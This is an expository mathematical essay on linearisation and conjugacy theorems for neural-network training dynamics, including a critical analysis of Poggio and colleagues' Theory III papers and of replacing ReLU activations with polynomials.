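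The saddle of the two-weight network has rates 1 and −1, which are resonant because 1 = 2·1 + 1·(−1). Sternberg's theorem therefore does not apply, but a C¹ conjugacy still exists, as it does at every hyperbolic saddle in the plane. This resonance occurs in two-layer linear networks with the square loss in general. Near zero weights, the leading non-constant part of the loss is a sum of products that each contain one weight from each layer. Reversing the signs of all the weights in one layer reverses the sign of this sum, so the nonzero Hessian eigenvalues at the origin come in pairs k and −k.

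### Sell's theorem and the escape from a saddle

Sternberg's theorem requires excluding infinitely many resonance relations, which is more than most applications need. George Sell's theorem of 1985 excludes resonances only up to some order Q and guarantees a conjugacy with K continuous derivatives. Let ρ₊ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest positive eigenvalue, and ρ₋ the same ratio for the absolute values of the negative ones. K is the largest whole number for which Q is the sum of two positive whole numbers, one at least Kρ₊ and the other at least Kρ₋. The wider the spread of eigenvalues of the same sign, the larger Q must be. If ρ₊ is 100, even one derivative requires excluding resonances up to at least order 101.

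*The Implicit Bias of Structured State Space Models Can Be Poisoned* (Slutzky, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) uses the theorem to prove a result about training. A structured state space model reads a sequence one entry at a time and updates a hidden state s to As + Bx, where x is the current entry. After the last entry, it outputs Cs. The output is linear in the input sequence but contains powers of A, so the training dynamics are nonlinear.

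In their setting, A is diagonal with d ≥ 8 entries a₁, …, a_d, and B and C are fixed with all entries equal to 1. The training labels come from a smaller model of the same kind, and the sequences have an odd length κ ≥ 7. The first training example is a 1 followed by zeros, and fitting it requires Σaₖ^(κ−1) = 1. With only this example, gradient flow from suitable small weights brings one entry of A close to 1 and leaves the others near 0, and the model gives nearly correct outputs on longer sequences too. The second example has its only 1 in the next-to-last place and adds the condition Σaₖ = 1. Its label is correct, and the solution with one entry equal to 1 and the rest 0 satisfies both conditions. But with both examples, gradient flow from the same starting weights converges to a different perfect fit, which gives wrong outputs on longer sequences.

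The proof compares the trajectory with a reference trajectory that starts nearby with a₁ = a₂. Symmetry keeps these two entries equal, so the reference cannot end at the good solution. The proof must then show that the actual trajectory stays close to the reference. This is difficult because both trajectories pass near a saddle where all the entries of A are equal, and small differences between the trajectories can grow exponentially with the time they spend there. Slutzky and colleagues found that existing bounds on this time were too weak.

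At the saddle, the Hessian has one eigenvalue of at least d − 1, and all the others share a single value between −1 and 0. Up to d − 2 copies of a number smaller than 1 in size cannot cancel the large eigenvalue, so there are no resonances up to order d − 2. The ratios ρ₊ and ρ₋ both equal 1, so the conjugacy has at least ⌊(d − 2)/2⌋ derivatives, which is three or more. The linear solution therefore bounds the escape time in a small ball around the saddle. For d = 8 and κ = 7, the eigenvalues are about 7.99 and −0.0073. Under the linearised flow, a displacement of 10⁻⁶ in an unstable direction would take about 1,260 units of time to reach 10⁻².

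When Slutzky and colleagues trained models in this setting, adding the second example raised the average error from 0.0013 to 0.050, on a scale where a model that always outputs zero has an error of 1. The theorem covers only models that are linear in their input, with fixed B and C, one original example, and a possibly very small set of starting weights. Slutzky and colleagues observed the same effect when a nonlinear network followed the state space model, but their proof does not extend to that case.

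### Stable manifolds and centre manifolds

Some features of a saddle are smooth even if no smooth conjugacy exists. By the stable manifold theorem, if a hyperbolic equilibrium has k stable directions, the points whose trajectories stay nearby and converge to it form a k-dimensional surface, the stable manifold. This surface is as smooth as the vector field and tangent to the stable directions at the equilibrium. According to the lecture notes *Stable Manifold Theorem* (1999), a smooth change of variables can map this surface to the stable manifold of the linearised system, even where Hartman's example rules out a smooth conjugacy for the whole system.

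In the system dx/dt = −x, dy/dt = y + x², linearisation predicts that points on the x axis converge to the origin. The points that actually converge form the stable manifold, the parabola y = −x²/3, which is tangent to the axis at the origin. In the two-weight network, the stable manifold of the saddle is the line a = −b. The stable manifold of a hyperbolic saddle with at least one unstable direction has zero volume, so gradient flow from randomly drawn weights has probability zero of converging to that saddle.

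If some eigenvalues are zero, the centre manifold theorem guarantees that a surface passes through the equilibrium tangent to the neutral directions. Trajectories that start on this surface stay on it as long as they remain near the equilibrium. If the other eigenvalues are all stable, nearby trajectories approach the surface exponentially fast, and the motion within it determines whether the equilibrium is stable.

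Consider the loss

L(x, y) = y²/2 + x²y + x⁴/4.

Its Hessian at the origin has eigenvalues 0 and 1, and x is the neutral direction. On the x axis the loss is x⁴/4, which suggests a minimum. But the flow is

dx/dt = −2xy − x³, dy/dt = −y − x²,

and y quickly settles near −x², not near 0. Substituting this value gives dx/dt ≈ 2x³ − x³ = x³, so x grows and the origin is unstable. The loss along the curve y = −x² is −x⁴/4, which confirms that the origin is not a minimum. The escape is slow, since x takes about 40 units of time to grow from 0.1 to 0.2.

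A theorem by Kenneth Palmer, which Mezić describes, combines this reduction with Hartman–Grobman. If the nonlinear terms are bounded and vary slowly enough, the system is topologically conjugate to one in which the hyperbolic directions follow their linearisation and the neutral directions separately follow a nonlinear equation. At the minimum (1, 1) of the two-weight network, the centre manifold is the hyperbola of minima, where every point is a fixed point of the flow. Palmer's conjugacy is only continuous, so it need not preserve the rates at which trajectories approach the centre manifold.

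Centre manifolds need not be unique. Mezić gives the example dx₁/dt = x₁², dx₂/dt = x₂, which he attributes to Kelley. For any constant A, the curve that follows the x₁ axis for x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ = Ae^(−1/x₁) for x₁ > 0 is a centre manifold. This rarely matters in calculations like the one above, because all these curves have the same power series at the origin.

### Comparing training runs

Linearisation compares a system with a simpler one, but conjugacy can also be used to compare two training runs if it can be detected from data. One approach uses the Koopman operator, which describes how functions of the state change over time. For a function g of the weights, the operator replaces g(w) with the value that g will have after the weights have moved for a time t from w. This operation is linear in g even if the dynamics are nonlinear. An eigenfunction is a function that the operator multiplies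 by e^(λt), where λ is the eigenvalue. In the one-weight example, h(x) = x/(1 − x/r) is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue −1.

*Applied Koopmanism* (2012) explains that the product of two eigenfunctions is also an eigenfunction, and its eigenvalue is the sum of theirs. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) notes that, near an equilibrium without resonances, the Koopman eigenvalues are therefore the integer combinations of the Jacobian's eigenvalues. A smooth conjugacy maps smooth eigenfunctions to smooth eigenfunctions with the same eigenvalues.

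In *Identifying Equivalent Training Dynamics*, Redman, Bello-Rivas and colleagues (2023) test whether two training runs have equivalent dynamics. For each run, they record the weights at successive training steps and fit a linear map that predicts each snapshot from earlier ones. They then compare the eigenvalues of the two maps. Reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights but not these eigenvalues, so the eigenvalues are better suited to the comparison. To judge whether the two sets of eigenvalues differ by more than chance, they shuffle eigenvalues between the sets and count how often the shuffled sets are at least as far apart as the original ones.

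Comparing Koopman eigenvalues is informative about whether two systems are smoothly conjugate, but a mismatch does not rule out topological conjugacy. The test relies on a theorem that two systems, each in the basin of a stable fixed point, are topologically conjugate exactly when their Koopman eigenvalues agree. This fails for dx/dt = −x and du/dt = −3u if only smooth eigenfunctions count. The two systems are topologically conjugate, but the first has eigenvalues −1, −2, −3 and so on, while the second has −3, −6, −9 and so on. If every continuous eigenfunction counts, all negative numbers are eigenvalues of both systems, because |x|^p has eigenvalue −p and |u|^p has eigenvalue −3p for any positive p.

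The method recovered a known equivalence between two optimisation algorithms, online mirror descent and online gradient descent. In 25% of the shuffles, the distance between them was at least as large as the original distance, so the test found no significant difference. This happened in 0% of the shuffles when either algorithm was compared with the bisection method, which is not equivalent to them.

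The results for neural networks are less clear. Redman and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 5, 10 or 40 units to recognise handwritten digits, and concluded that the narrowest and widest have non-conjugate dynamics. The eigenvalues of these two networks barely overlapped, while those of the networks with 10 and 40 units were closer. But 55% of the shuffles between widths 5 and 40 gave a distance at least as large as the original, so the difference was far from significant. They also found differences between two convolutional networks, LeNet and ResNet-20, in the first few hundred training steps. They attributed these to architecture, but they had trained LeNet on handwritten digits and ResNet-20 on colour photographs, so the data may be responsible.

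The last comparison concerns grokking, in which a network starts to predict new examples correctly long after it has fitted its training data. Redman and colleagues trained small transformers on modular addition and prevented grokking in some of them by constraining the size of the weights. In the first 100 steps, the loss on new examples was almost the same with and without the constraint, but the eigenvalues differed. The unconstrained networks had a pair of eigenvalues of magnitude greater than 1, which correspond to growing modes. In the basin of a stable fixed point, no continuous eigenfunction can have such an eigenvalue, because its values would grow without bound along trajectories that converge to the fixed point. The theorem behind the test therefore does not cover these fitted eigenvalues, though they may still be useful as an early sign of grokking.

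## Did the Theory III papers extend the linear results to deep networks?

Tomaso Poggio and his co-authors tried three times to extend the results for linear networks to deep ones. They issued the first paper on 30 December 2017, revised it the next month, and later marked it as replaced by *Theory IIIb*, dated June 2018. A third version replaced both in 2019. The first two papers linearise the training dynamics at a minimum, but this argument fails even for some very small networks. The third drops most of the linearisation and reaches weaker conclusions.

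All three papers are about overfitting. Poggio and colleagues trained convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position of an image, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of colour photographs in ten classes. A network with about 10,000 weights could fit subsets of the photographs even when the labels were random, so it had the capacity to memorise. Yet when the researchers trained increasingly wide networks on 50,000 photographs, the classification error on new photographs did not rise, even with more weights than examples, although the cross-entropy loss did. Linear models suggested an explanation, since gradient descent on them finds the minimum-norm or maximum-margin solution without any penalty on the weights.

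### The claim in the first paper

According to the main proposition of the first paper, when a deep network is trained with the square loss, the loss is quadratic and degenerate near a stable equilibrium of the weights where the loss is zero.

The gradient is zero at an equilibrium, so the Taylor expansion of the loss begins with the quadratic terms. The proof then uses a rank bound to show that the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue. At zero loss, the Hessian block for one layer has a rank of at most n times the width of the narrowest layer from that layer's output onwards, where n is the number of examples. If the layer has more weights than this, the block is singular. For example, a fully connected layer from 3,072 inputs to 100 hidden units has 307,200 weights. If the network has ten outputs, the rank is at most 10n, so any training set of fewer than 30,720 examples guarantees a zero eigenvalue.

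This establishes the first terms of an expansion, but Poggio and colleagues also claimed informally that gradient descent near such a minimum is topologically equivalent to gradient descent on a linear network. The Hartman–Grobman theorem does not justify this claim, because it excludes zero eigenvalues. In the two-weight network with target 1, the loss at (1 + u, 1 − u) is u⁴/2, while the quadratic approximation around (1, 1) is zero for every u.

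The equivalence does hold near that minimum, where the minima form a smooth curve and the loss curves upwards on both sides of it. If the target is 0 instead of 1, it fails. The loss is then (ab)²/2, and the origin is a stable equilibrium with zero loss, as the proposition requires. The Hessian at the origin is zero, so the linearised flow leaves every point where it is. The true flow,

da/dt = −ab², db/dt = −a²b,

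moves every point that is not on one of the axes. A conjugacy has to match equilibria with equilibria, so none exists here. Such cases are rare, since the perfect fits form a smooth surface for almost every data set, but a proof of equivalence would have to exclude them and use a different theorem.

Poggio and colleagues acknowledged that their paper was at "the level of formal rigor of a physicist (not a mathematician)". They also assumed that motion in the neutral directions is not unstable, on the grounds that trained networks behave that way in practice.

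According to an appendix, the minimum-norm property is not guaranteed for networks trained with the square loss. In linear regression, the neutral directions stay the same throughout training, and the weights never move along them. In a network, these directions depend on the weights, so they change during training. Early steps can therefore move the weights in a direction that later becomes neutral, and nothing afterwards removes that movement.

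### The perturbation experiment

If a minimum is a flat valley, further training should undo the part of any added weight noise that raises the loss and leave the part along the valley floor. Over m rounds of noise and retraining, the leftover parts add up to a random walk whose distance from its start grows like √m. Poggio and colleagues therefore predicted that the training loss would recover after each round, while the norm of the weights and the loss on new examples would grow.

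They tested this on CIFAR-10 in the first paper, and Poggio and colleagues reported the experiment again in *Theory IIIb*. The network had four convolutional layers, with 16, 32, 64 and 128 channels, and one fully connected layer. They trained it by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, without weight decay or data augmentation. After about 1,800 epochs, or passes through the training data, it classified every training example correctly. From then until epoch 7,500, they added Gaussian noise to every layer every 100 epochs, with a standard deviation equal to a quarter of that of the layer's weights. Both papers also include a run without noise.

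After the perturbations, the training loss returned to its original level, but the test loss and the norm of the weights kept growing. For comparison, Poggio and colleagues fitted a degree-30 polynomial, which is linear in its 31 coefficients, to nine points on a sine curve. This left at least 22 neutral directions. They added noise every 4,000 steps and judged the two cases to be similar.

These results are expected at a loss minimum with many neutral directions, but they do not test the rest of the theory.

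In high dimensions, noise that is independent of the weights is almost perpendicular to them, so adding it increases their norm whatever the loss looks like. If the noise keeps its initial size and the weights in each layer average about zero, each round adds about a sixteenth of the original squared norm. After 57 rounds, the squared norm would be about 4.6 times the original even without retraining. The growth in norm therefore shows only that retraining does not remove most of the noise.

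Noise of this size is also too large for a local test of the quadratic approximation. The training loss recovers, which shows that training can reach low-loss weights from the perturbed ones, but this could happen even if the approximation were poor.

The rise in test loss is also hard to interpret. With cross-entropy, larger outputs raise the loss on every example that the network gets wrong, so a larger weight norm can increase the test loss without changing any classification. The experiment did not compare the solution found before the noise with a minimum-norm solution, which is what the theory is about.

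### Adding weight decay

In *Theory IIIb*, Poggio and colleagues tried to meet the conditions of the Hartman–Grobman theorem by adding weight decay to the loss, a penalty of strength λ proportional to the squared length of the weights. With the square loss, an overparametrised network has degenerate minima, and they expected the penalty to make every eigenvalue positive. An exponential-type loss has no minimum at finite weights, and the penalty creates one.

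Poggio and colleagues then argued that for any λ > 0 the minimum is hyperbolic, so the nonlinear flow is topologically conjugate to its linearisation, which converges to a minimum-norm solution. Because this holds however small λ is, they reasoned, it should also hold in the limit as λ goes to zero. They compared this limit to the usual definition of the pseudoinverse, the matrix that gives the minimum-norm solution in linear regression.

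The theorem in the Theory III papers covers networks that classify all training examples correctly under the exponential loss. According to the theorem, the flow near an asymptotic equilibrium is topologically equivalent to the linearised flow, and each layer's weights converge, up to scale, to a local minimum-norm solution. "Local" means relative to the particular minimum that training approaches. Theory III replaces the ReLU with a polynomial approximation to satisfy the theorem's smoothness condition.

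Each step of this argument has a counterexample with four weights or fewer.

### A penalty can leave a circle of minima

Consider a linear network with one input, two hidden units and one output. If the input is 1, the output is a·b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, where b holds the weights into the hidden units and a the weights out of them. With target 1 and weight decay, the loss is

(a·b − 1)²/2 + λ(|a|² + |b|²)/2.

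For λ between 0 and 1, the minima are the points with a = b and |a|² = 1 − λ. They form a circle, because rotating a and b by the same angle changes neither the output nor the penalty. The Hessian at each minimum has a zero eigenvalue (the others are 2(1 − λ), 2λ and 2λ), so no minimum is hyperbolic, however small λ is.

*Theory IIIb* gives the wrong formula for the Hessian. For the square loss, it gives a sum of products of first derivatives plus a positive multiple of the identity, so all its eigenvalues are positive. This formula omits the term containing the errors, which is zero at a perfect fit but not at the minimum of the penalised loss. In the example, the output at the minimum is 1 − λ and the error is λ. Along the circle, the omitted term contributes −λ, which cancels the +λ from the penalty.

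The exponential loss, for which Poggio and colleagues stated their theorem, has the same problem. If the loss is e^(−a·b) plus the same penalty, the minima satisfy a = b and |a|² = ln(1/λ), which is again a circle. The data terms and the penalty balance at these minima, where e^(−a·b) equals λ, so the data terms are as large as the penalty for every λ. This contradicts their argument that the data terms shrink exponentially and leave the penalty to provide stability.

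The example does not depend on the network being linear. With a ReLU on each hidden unit, the output is still a·b wherever both entries of b are positive, so a quarter of the circle remains. More generally, two ReLU units whose incoming weights point in the same direction can exchange weight in this way.

Weight decay does work in some networks. In the two-weight network with target 1, the penalised loss has two isolated minima, (√(1 − λ), √(1 − λ)) and its negative. The Hessian has eigenvalues 2(1 − λ) and 2λ at both minima, so the Hartman–Grobman theorem applies there. The remaining steps can be checked on this network.

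### What the conjugacy does not carry over

If the minimum is hyperbolic, the conjugacy maps the equilibrium of the nonlinear system to that of the linear one, even if they lie at different points. For example, gradient flow on (w − 5)²/2 is conjugate to gradient flow on w²/2, although the first converges to 5 and the second to 0. A small norm in one system therefore implies nothing about the norm in the other. A hyperbolic minimum is also the only equilibrium in its neighbourhood, so there are no other nearby solutions to compare its norm with.

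A smooth, invertible change of variables can also alter the limiting direction. In the classification example with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 2), the weights grow in the direction (1, ½). Doubling the second coordinate is such a change of variables, and it produces a flow whose trajectories grow in the direction (1, 1).

For the exponential loss, Poggio and colleagues constructed a conjugacy between a deep nonlinear network and a deep linear one, with a separate map for each eigenvector:

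h(x) = sgn(x)|x|^(ν/μ).

Here μ and ν are corresponding eigenvalues of the nonlinear and linear networks. When ν/μ = ½, this is the map that turned parabolas into straight rays in the discussion of what a conjugacy loses. The map and its inverse are both differentiable only if μ = ν, and the Theory III papers left open whether a linear network can match the nonlinear network's eigenvalues.

Topological conjugacy also cannot distinguish networks that predict well from networks that do not, because any two hyperbolic minima with the same number of weights are locally conjugate. This includes the minima a network reaches on CIFAR-10 with true labels and with random labels, even though the network trained on random labels predicts new images no better than chance. Poggio and colleagues could reply that the two solutions differ in norm and margin, which is plausible, but a conjugacy does not preserve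 those quantities.

In *Theory IIIb*, Poggio and colleagues noted that the minimum norm refers to the coordinates of the linearised system, which may differ from the original weights. They also claimed to explain only why the test error does not get worse as a network grows, not why it is low in the first place.

In some passages, the Theory III papers linearised the exponential loss without any penalty at large but finite weights, where no equilibrium exists. Near a point where the gradient is not zero, a smooth change of coordinates turns any smooth flow into uniform motion along straight lines. A local equivalence at such a point therefore holds for every network and gives no information about where training goes.

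### The order of the two limits

The last step takes λ to zero after training has converged. Training without weight decay sets λ to zero first and then runs for a long time. The two procedures can give different answers, even in linear regression.

In the earlier example with the single input (1, 2) and target 1, the penalised loss has one minimum, at (1, 2)/(5 + λ). As λ goes to zero, this minimum approaches the minimum-norm solution (0.2, 0.4), whatever the starting weights. Without a penalty, the end point depends on the starting weights, and training from (1, 1) ends at (0.6, 0.2).

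In the two-weight network, the flow with weight decay is

da/dt = b(1 − ab) − λa, db/dt = a(1 − ab) − λb.

The penalty makes the difference a² − b², which is otherwise constant, change at the rate −2λ(a² − b²), so it decays to zero like e^(−2λt).

Suppose training starts at a = √1.5 and b = 0, where a² − b² = 1.5. Without weight decay, the weights end at a = √2 and b = 1/√2, and their squared length is 2.5. The smallest squared length of any perfect fit is 2, at a = b = 1. With weight decay, the weights end at a = b = √(1 − λ), and their squared length tends to 2 as λ goes to zero.

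With λ = 0.001, the weights reach the valley floor near (1.41, 0.71) within a few units of time. They then move slowly along it towards (1, 1), and a² − b² halves about every 347 units. How close they get to the minimum-norm solution therefore depends on the product of λ and the training time, so a very small λ has no visible effect unless training is very long.

Poggio and colleagues recognised this exception. They wrote that with the square loss the norm of the solution depends on the trajectory, and they excluded deep networks with this loss from the minimum-norm result. A figure in their first paper also suggests that the losses differ. The classification error on CIFAR-10 did show overfitting with the square loss, 2,000 training examples and 188,810 weights.

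For the exponential loss, the Theory III papers argued that the starting point no longer matters because the weights grow without bound. This is correct in the two-weight network. The difference a² − b² stays constant while both weights go to infinity, so a/b tends to 1 from every start that leads to correct classification with positive weights. For linear classifiers, too, the penalised solution as λ vanishes and the unpenalised flow both converge to the maximum-margin direction. But each of these results has its own proof, and neither follows from linearising at an equilibrium.

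For networks in general, the normalised weights can depend on the starting point even with the exponential loss, contrary to a proposition in *Theory IIIb*. In the network with output a·b, for example, a run that starts with a = b on the first axis stays on that axis, and one that starts on the second axis stays there. These two solutions compute the same function, but in other networks, solutions from different starting points may compute different functions.

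### A stronger equivalence for the square loss

Poggio and colleagues excluded the square loss from the minimum-norm result but claimed a stronger kind of equivalence for it. At a perfect fit, the Hessian is, up to a constant factor, the sum over the examples of gₙgₙᵀ, where gₙ is the gradient of the network's output on example n with respect to all the weights. Linear regression has the same Hessian when its inputs are the vectors gₙ, which Poggio and colleagues called virtual data. Each virtual input has one entry per weight, even if the original inputs were much smaller. They concluded that near the minimum the network is differentiably conjugate to a linear network trained on the virtual data.

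The Hessians match, but that does not make the two systems differentiably conjugate on a whole neighbourhood, because a differentiable conjugacy must preserve the eigenvalues at every equilibrium in it. In the two-weight network with target 1, the curvature across the valley is a² + b², which is 2 at (1, 1) and larger at every other minimum nearby, whereas in linear regression it is the same at all minima. The two systems are therefore not differentiably conjugate on any neighbourhood of (1, 1).

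With weight decay, the minimum of the two-weight network is hyperbolic, so by Hartman's theorem the training dynamics near it are differentiably conjugate to their linearisation. But this linearisation is no longer regression on the virtual data. Its eigenvalues are 2(1 − λ) and 2λ, while those of the penalised regression are 2 − λ and λ. The network relaxes twice as fast along the slow direction, in which weight decay shortens the weights, because the error term that the regression omits contributes as much as the penalty.

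For the exponential loss, Poggio and colleagues compared the network with a deep linear one and did not claim a differentiable equivalence to a one-layer linear model. They chose the deep model because they had observed that the second derivatives across layers give the Hessian more distinct eigenvalues than there are training examples, which a one-layer model cannot reproduce.

### The flow of normalised weights

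The version that replaced these papers takes a different route. Banburski, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Theory III*, separate the length of the weights from their direction. They write the matrix of each layer as Wₖ = ρₖVₖ, where ρₖ is its length and Vₖ has length 1. In a ReLU network without bias terms in the hidden layers, multiplying the weights of one layer by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. The output is therefore

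f(W; x) = ρ f(V; x),

where ρ is the product of all the ρₖ. The classification depends only on the sign of the output, so only the directions Vₖ matter for it.

Under gradient flow on the exponential loss, the directions obey

dVₖ/dt = (ρ/ρₖ²) Σₙ e^(−ρyₙf(V;xₙ)) yₙ (∂f(V;xₙ)/∂Vₖ − Vₖf(V;xₙ)).

The bracket is the part of the gradient perpendicular to Vₖ, so each Vₖ rotates without changing length. This flow can have equilibria even though the original weights go to infinity, which avoids one of the difficulties that weight decay was meant to solve.

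The squared length ρₖ² increases at the same rate in every layer. For example, in the two-weight network with the exponential loss and a = b, the product s = ab obeys ds/dt = 2s·e^(−s), so s grows like log t plus a smaller term of order log log t, and each weight grows like √(log t). Banburski and colleagues find that the product of the lengths grows faster than log t in deeper networks, while each layer's length grows more slowly.

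Their main theorem assumes that at some point in training the network classifies every training example correctly. From then on, they compare ordinary gradient flow with gradient flow explicitly constrained to keep every Vₖ at length 1. The two flows of Vₖ differ only by a factor of ρₖ², so they have the same equilibria. As ρ goes to infinity, these equilibria become maximum-margin solutions, which equivalently give the smallest weights for which yₙf(W; xₙ) is at least 1 on every example.

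Weight normalisation, which trains the length and direction of the weights as separate parameters, follows the constrained flow, so it should approach the same solutions as ordinary gradient flow at a different speed. For a linear classifier with one support vector, Banburski and colleagues calculate that the error in direction falls like t^(−½ log t) with weight normalisation, compared with 1/log t for ordinary gradient flow.

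This is a more suitable approach than linearising the original weights, but the proof is incomplete. One step assumes that the example with the smallest margin, or a group of examples with equal margins, eventually dominates the gradient. If a single example dominates, a linear network is at equilibrium only when its weights point along that example. In the two-point example the maximum-margin direction is (1, ½), which is parallel to neither (1, 0) nor (0, 2), and both points contribute to the gradient in a fixed proportion late in training. The equilibrium condition therefore has to use a weighted sum over all the support vectors. Banburski and colleagues acknowledge that the assumed domination may never occur in a finite training run, and that they have not proved that a network can satisfy the equilibrium equations.

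They no longer claim that the equilibria are hyperbolic. They write that this seems difficult to decide for nonlinear networks with several layers, and argue only that some equilibria are likely to be minima, because gradient descent rarely gets stuck at saddles. Poggio and colleagues had called the flow under the exponential loss hyperbolic in *Theory IIIb*, but in a review from the same year, *Theoretical Issues in Deep Networks*, Poggio, Banburski and Liao (2019) describe the minima at infinity as completely degenerate, meaning that every eigenvalue of the Hessian is zero.

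The new version also states that there are several maximum-margin solutions and that the starting weights influence which one training approaches. In a small ReLU network, the starting weights can halve the margin. Suppose the input is (1, 2) with label +1, and each of two hidden units receives one entry, so the output is a₁σ(b₁) + a₂σ(2b₂). If both layers have length 1, the largest possible output is 2, which requires using only the second unit. But if b₂ is negative at the start, the second unit outputs zero and its weights never move. If a₁ and b₁ are positive at the start, the network classifies the example correctly from the beginning, and the directions of its layers converge to the solution that uses only the first unit, with a margin of 1.

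There is some evidence that the norm of the weights matters for prediction, as the theory suggests. Poggio and colleagues trained three-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. All of the networks classified the training set perfectly, but their test losses differed. After the researchers divided each layer's weights by their norm, test loss increased linearly with training loss, with a slope of 1. This relation across trained networks does not show that gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest norm.

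Mor Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, and separately Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li, published results on margins in deep networks in 2019. Poggio and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups' results include some of their own and many more.

Banburski and colleagues also narrow the claim about overfitting. The control of weight length they describe explains why training error approaches test error as the number of examples grows for a fixed network. They state that it does not explain why networks with far more weights than examples predict well, which was the question that motivated the first paper.

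## Can ReLU be replaced by a smooth function?

The loss of a ReLU network has no Hessian at some weight settings, so linearisation theorems do not cover it everywhere. Poggio and colleagues therefore replaced each ReLU with a polynomial. Polynomial networks can match the accuracy of ReLU networks, but they have different equilibria and different curvature near the ReLU's kink. They also lack a scaling property that other parts of the Theory III argument need. Mathematicians have since proved some results for the ReLU itself, including one that uses linearisation to show that gradient descent avoids most saddles of a small network.

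### Where the Hessian is missing

The slope of the ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 when z, the weighted sum that a hidden unit receives, rises through zero. When a change in the weights moves z across zero for a training example, the unit switches on or off for that example, and the example's contribution to the gradient can jump.

In a two-layer ReLU network, the weights at which a given example switches a given unit on or off form a hyperplane. *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (2025) explains that these hyperplanes divide the weight space into cells, and that the square loss is a polynomial on each cell. If an equilibrium lies inside a cell, the Hessian exists there and local results for smooth losses apply.

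But "nearby" may mean very close. With 100 hidden units and 10,000 examples, there are a million hyperplanes. If the million values of z are spread evenly over a range of about 1, the one closest to zero is about a millionth. Crossing one hyperplane changes only one example's contribution to the gradient, so a linearisation may remain roughly right over a longer distance. The theorems do not guarantee this.

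The theorems do not cover an equilibrium on a boundary. In the two-weight network with a ReLU and target 1, the output is b·max(a, 0), and near the perfect fits the network is identical to the linear one. But if training starts with a > 0 and b < −a, the output is negative, and gradient flow raises it by shrinking a. From (0.5, −1), the weights reach (0, −0.87) at about t = 0.45 and stop there, because the gradient is zero for a < 0. The loss there is ½, and no nearby point has a lower loss.

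A linear flow keeps distinct points distinct forever, but here all starting points on one curve a² − b² = constant reach the same point within a finite time. This flow is therefore not conjugate to a linear flow, even by a map that is only continuous.

The starting points that end on the boundary fill a whole region of the plane, so a random start can easily be one of them. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) proves a similar result for a more realistic task, in which one ReLU unit learns to add two numbers modulo p. For an open set of starting weights, the unit ends up active on exactly one pair of numbers. All 2(p − 1) pairs that share one number with that pair, in the same position, end up exactly on the kink.

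### Polynomial networks

If every activation is a polynomial, the network's output is a polynomial in the weights, and the square loss has derivatives of every order. *Theory of Deep Learning II* (Liao and Poggio, 2017) uses the polynomial form to count the solutions that fit the training data exactly. Fitting N examples means solving N equations f(xₙ) = yₙ. For a network with d layers and activations of degree ℓ, the paper takes each equation to have degree ℓ^d. Bezout's theorem bounds the number of isolated solutions of a polynomial system with as many equations as unknowns by the product of the degrees, which is ℓ^(Nd) here.

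Most of these solutions may involve complex numbers. Liao and Poggio cite an estimate of ℓ^(Nd/2) for the number of real solutions, which they put as high as 2^100,000 for CIFAR-10. That figure matches the estimate for quadratic activations, four layers and 50,000 examples. With more weights than examples, each isolated solution becomes a continuous region of solutions.

They called the argument qualitative for ReLU networks, because approximating the outputs well does not mean approximating the number of solutions well. A single weight w shows how far the count can be off. The best quadratic approximation to the ReLU on [−1, 1] is

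p(z) = z²/2 + z/2 + 1/16,

which is never wrong by more than 1/16 on that interval. With input 1 and target ½, the ReLU has one perfect fit, w = 0.5. The quadratic has two, at about 0.56 and −1.56, and at the second the ReLU would output zero.

With target 0, the substitution errs in the opposite direction, because it can create the hyperbolicity that the Hartman–Grobman theorem requires and the original network lacks. Every w ≤ 0 is a perfect fit for the ReLU, so the minima form a half-line and are degenerate. The quadratic has only two perfect fits, at about −0.15 and −0.85, and the loss has curvature 0.125 at both, so they are hyperbolic. A polynomial of higher degree would have the same problem, since a nonconstant polynomial equals 0 at only finitely many points.

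Liao and Poggio also defended the replacement empirically, since a theory of polynomial networks would still be informative if such networks behave like ReLU networks in practice. They found similar performance as long as the polynomial approximates the ReLU well, especially near zero. A supplement to *Theory III* reports that five-layer networks with degree-10 polynomials in place of the ReLU reached similar training and test error on CIFAR-10. These experiments show that gradient descent can train polynomial networks to comparable accuracy, but they do not compare the Hessians or training paths of the two kinds of network.

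### How close a smooth function can get

The ReLU equals (z + |z|)/2, so approximating it is the same problem as approximating the absolute value, which mathematicians have studied since 1908. *Rational approximation of the absolute value function from measurements* (2020) reports that, for large n, the best polynomial of degree n approximates |z| on [−1, 1] to within about 0.28/n. The error for the ReLU is half that, so a degree-10 polynomial can come within about 0.014, and an error of 0.001 requires a degree of about 140. *Reliably Learning the ReLU in Polynomial Time* (Goel, Kanade and colleagues, 2016) also shows that a degree of order 1/ε is enough for an error of ε, and notes that this is essentially the lowest degree possible.

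ReLU's kink at zero causes most of the difficulty. Koehler and Risteski (2018), in *Representational Power of ReLU Networks and Polynomial Kernels*, construct polynomials whose degree grows only like log²(1/ε) by giving up accuracy near zero. This suits their purpose, prediction from noisy data, but would not suit a study of equilibria on the kink.

These bounds also apply only on a fixed interval. Outside it, the polynomial's highest power dominates. At z = −3, for example, the quadratic above gives about 3.1, while the ReLU gives 0. The main Theory III theorem assumes the exponential loss, under which the weights grow without bound, so the values of z eventually leave any interval chosen in advance.

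Local analysis depends on derivatives, and a smooth function approximates the ReLU's derivative much less well than the ReLU itself. The ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, but the slope of a smooth substitute changes continuously. The substitute's slope at zero must differ from 0 or from 1 by at least ½, and it stays near that value on both sides. So on at least one side, the slope close to zero is wrong by about ½ or more, however small the error in the function itself.

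The second derivative gets worse as the approximation gets better. Let s be any twice differentiable function within ε of the ReLU on [−1, 1]. For a small distance h,

s(h) + s(−h) − 2s(0) ≥ (h − ε) − ε − 2ε = h − 4ε.

The left side is at most h² times the largest second derivative of s between −h and h. Choosing h = 8ε, which lies in the interval if ε is at most 1/8, shows that this derivative is at least 1/(16ε). For an error of 0.014, the second derivative must reach at least about 4.5 somewhere near zero, and for an error of 0.001 it must reach at least 62.

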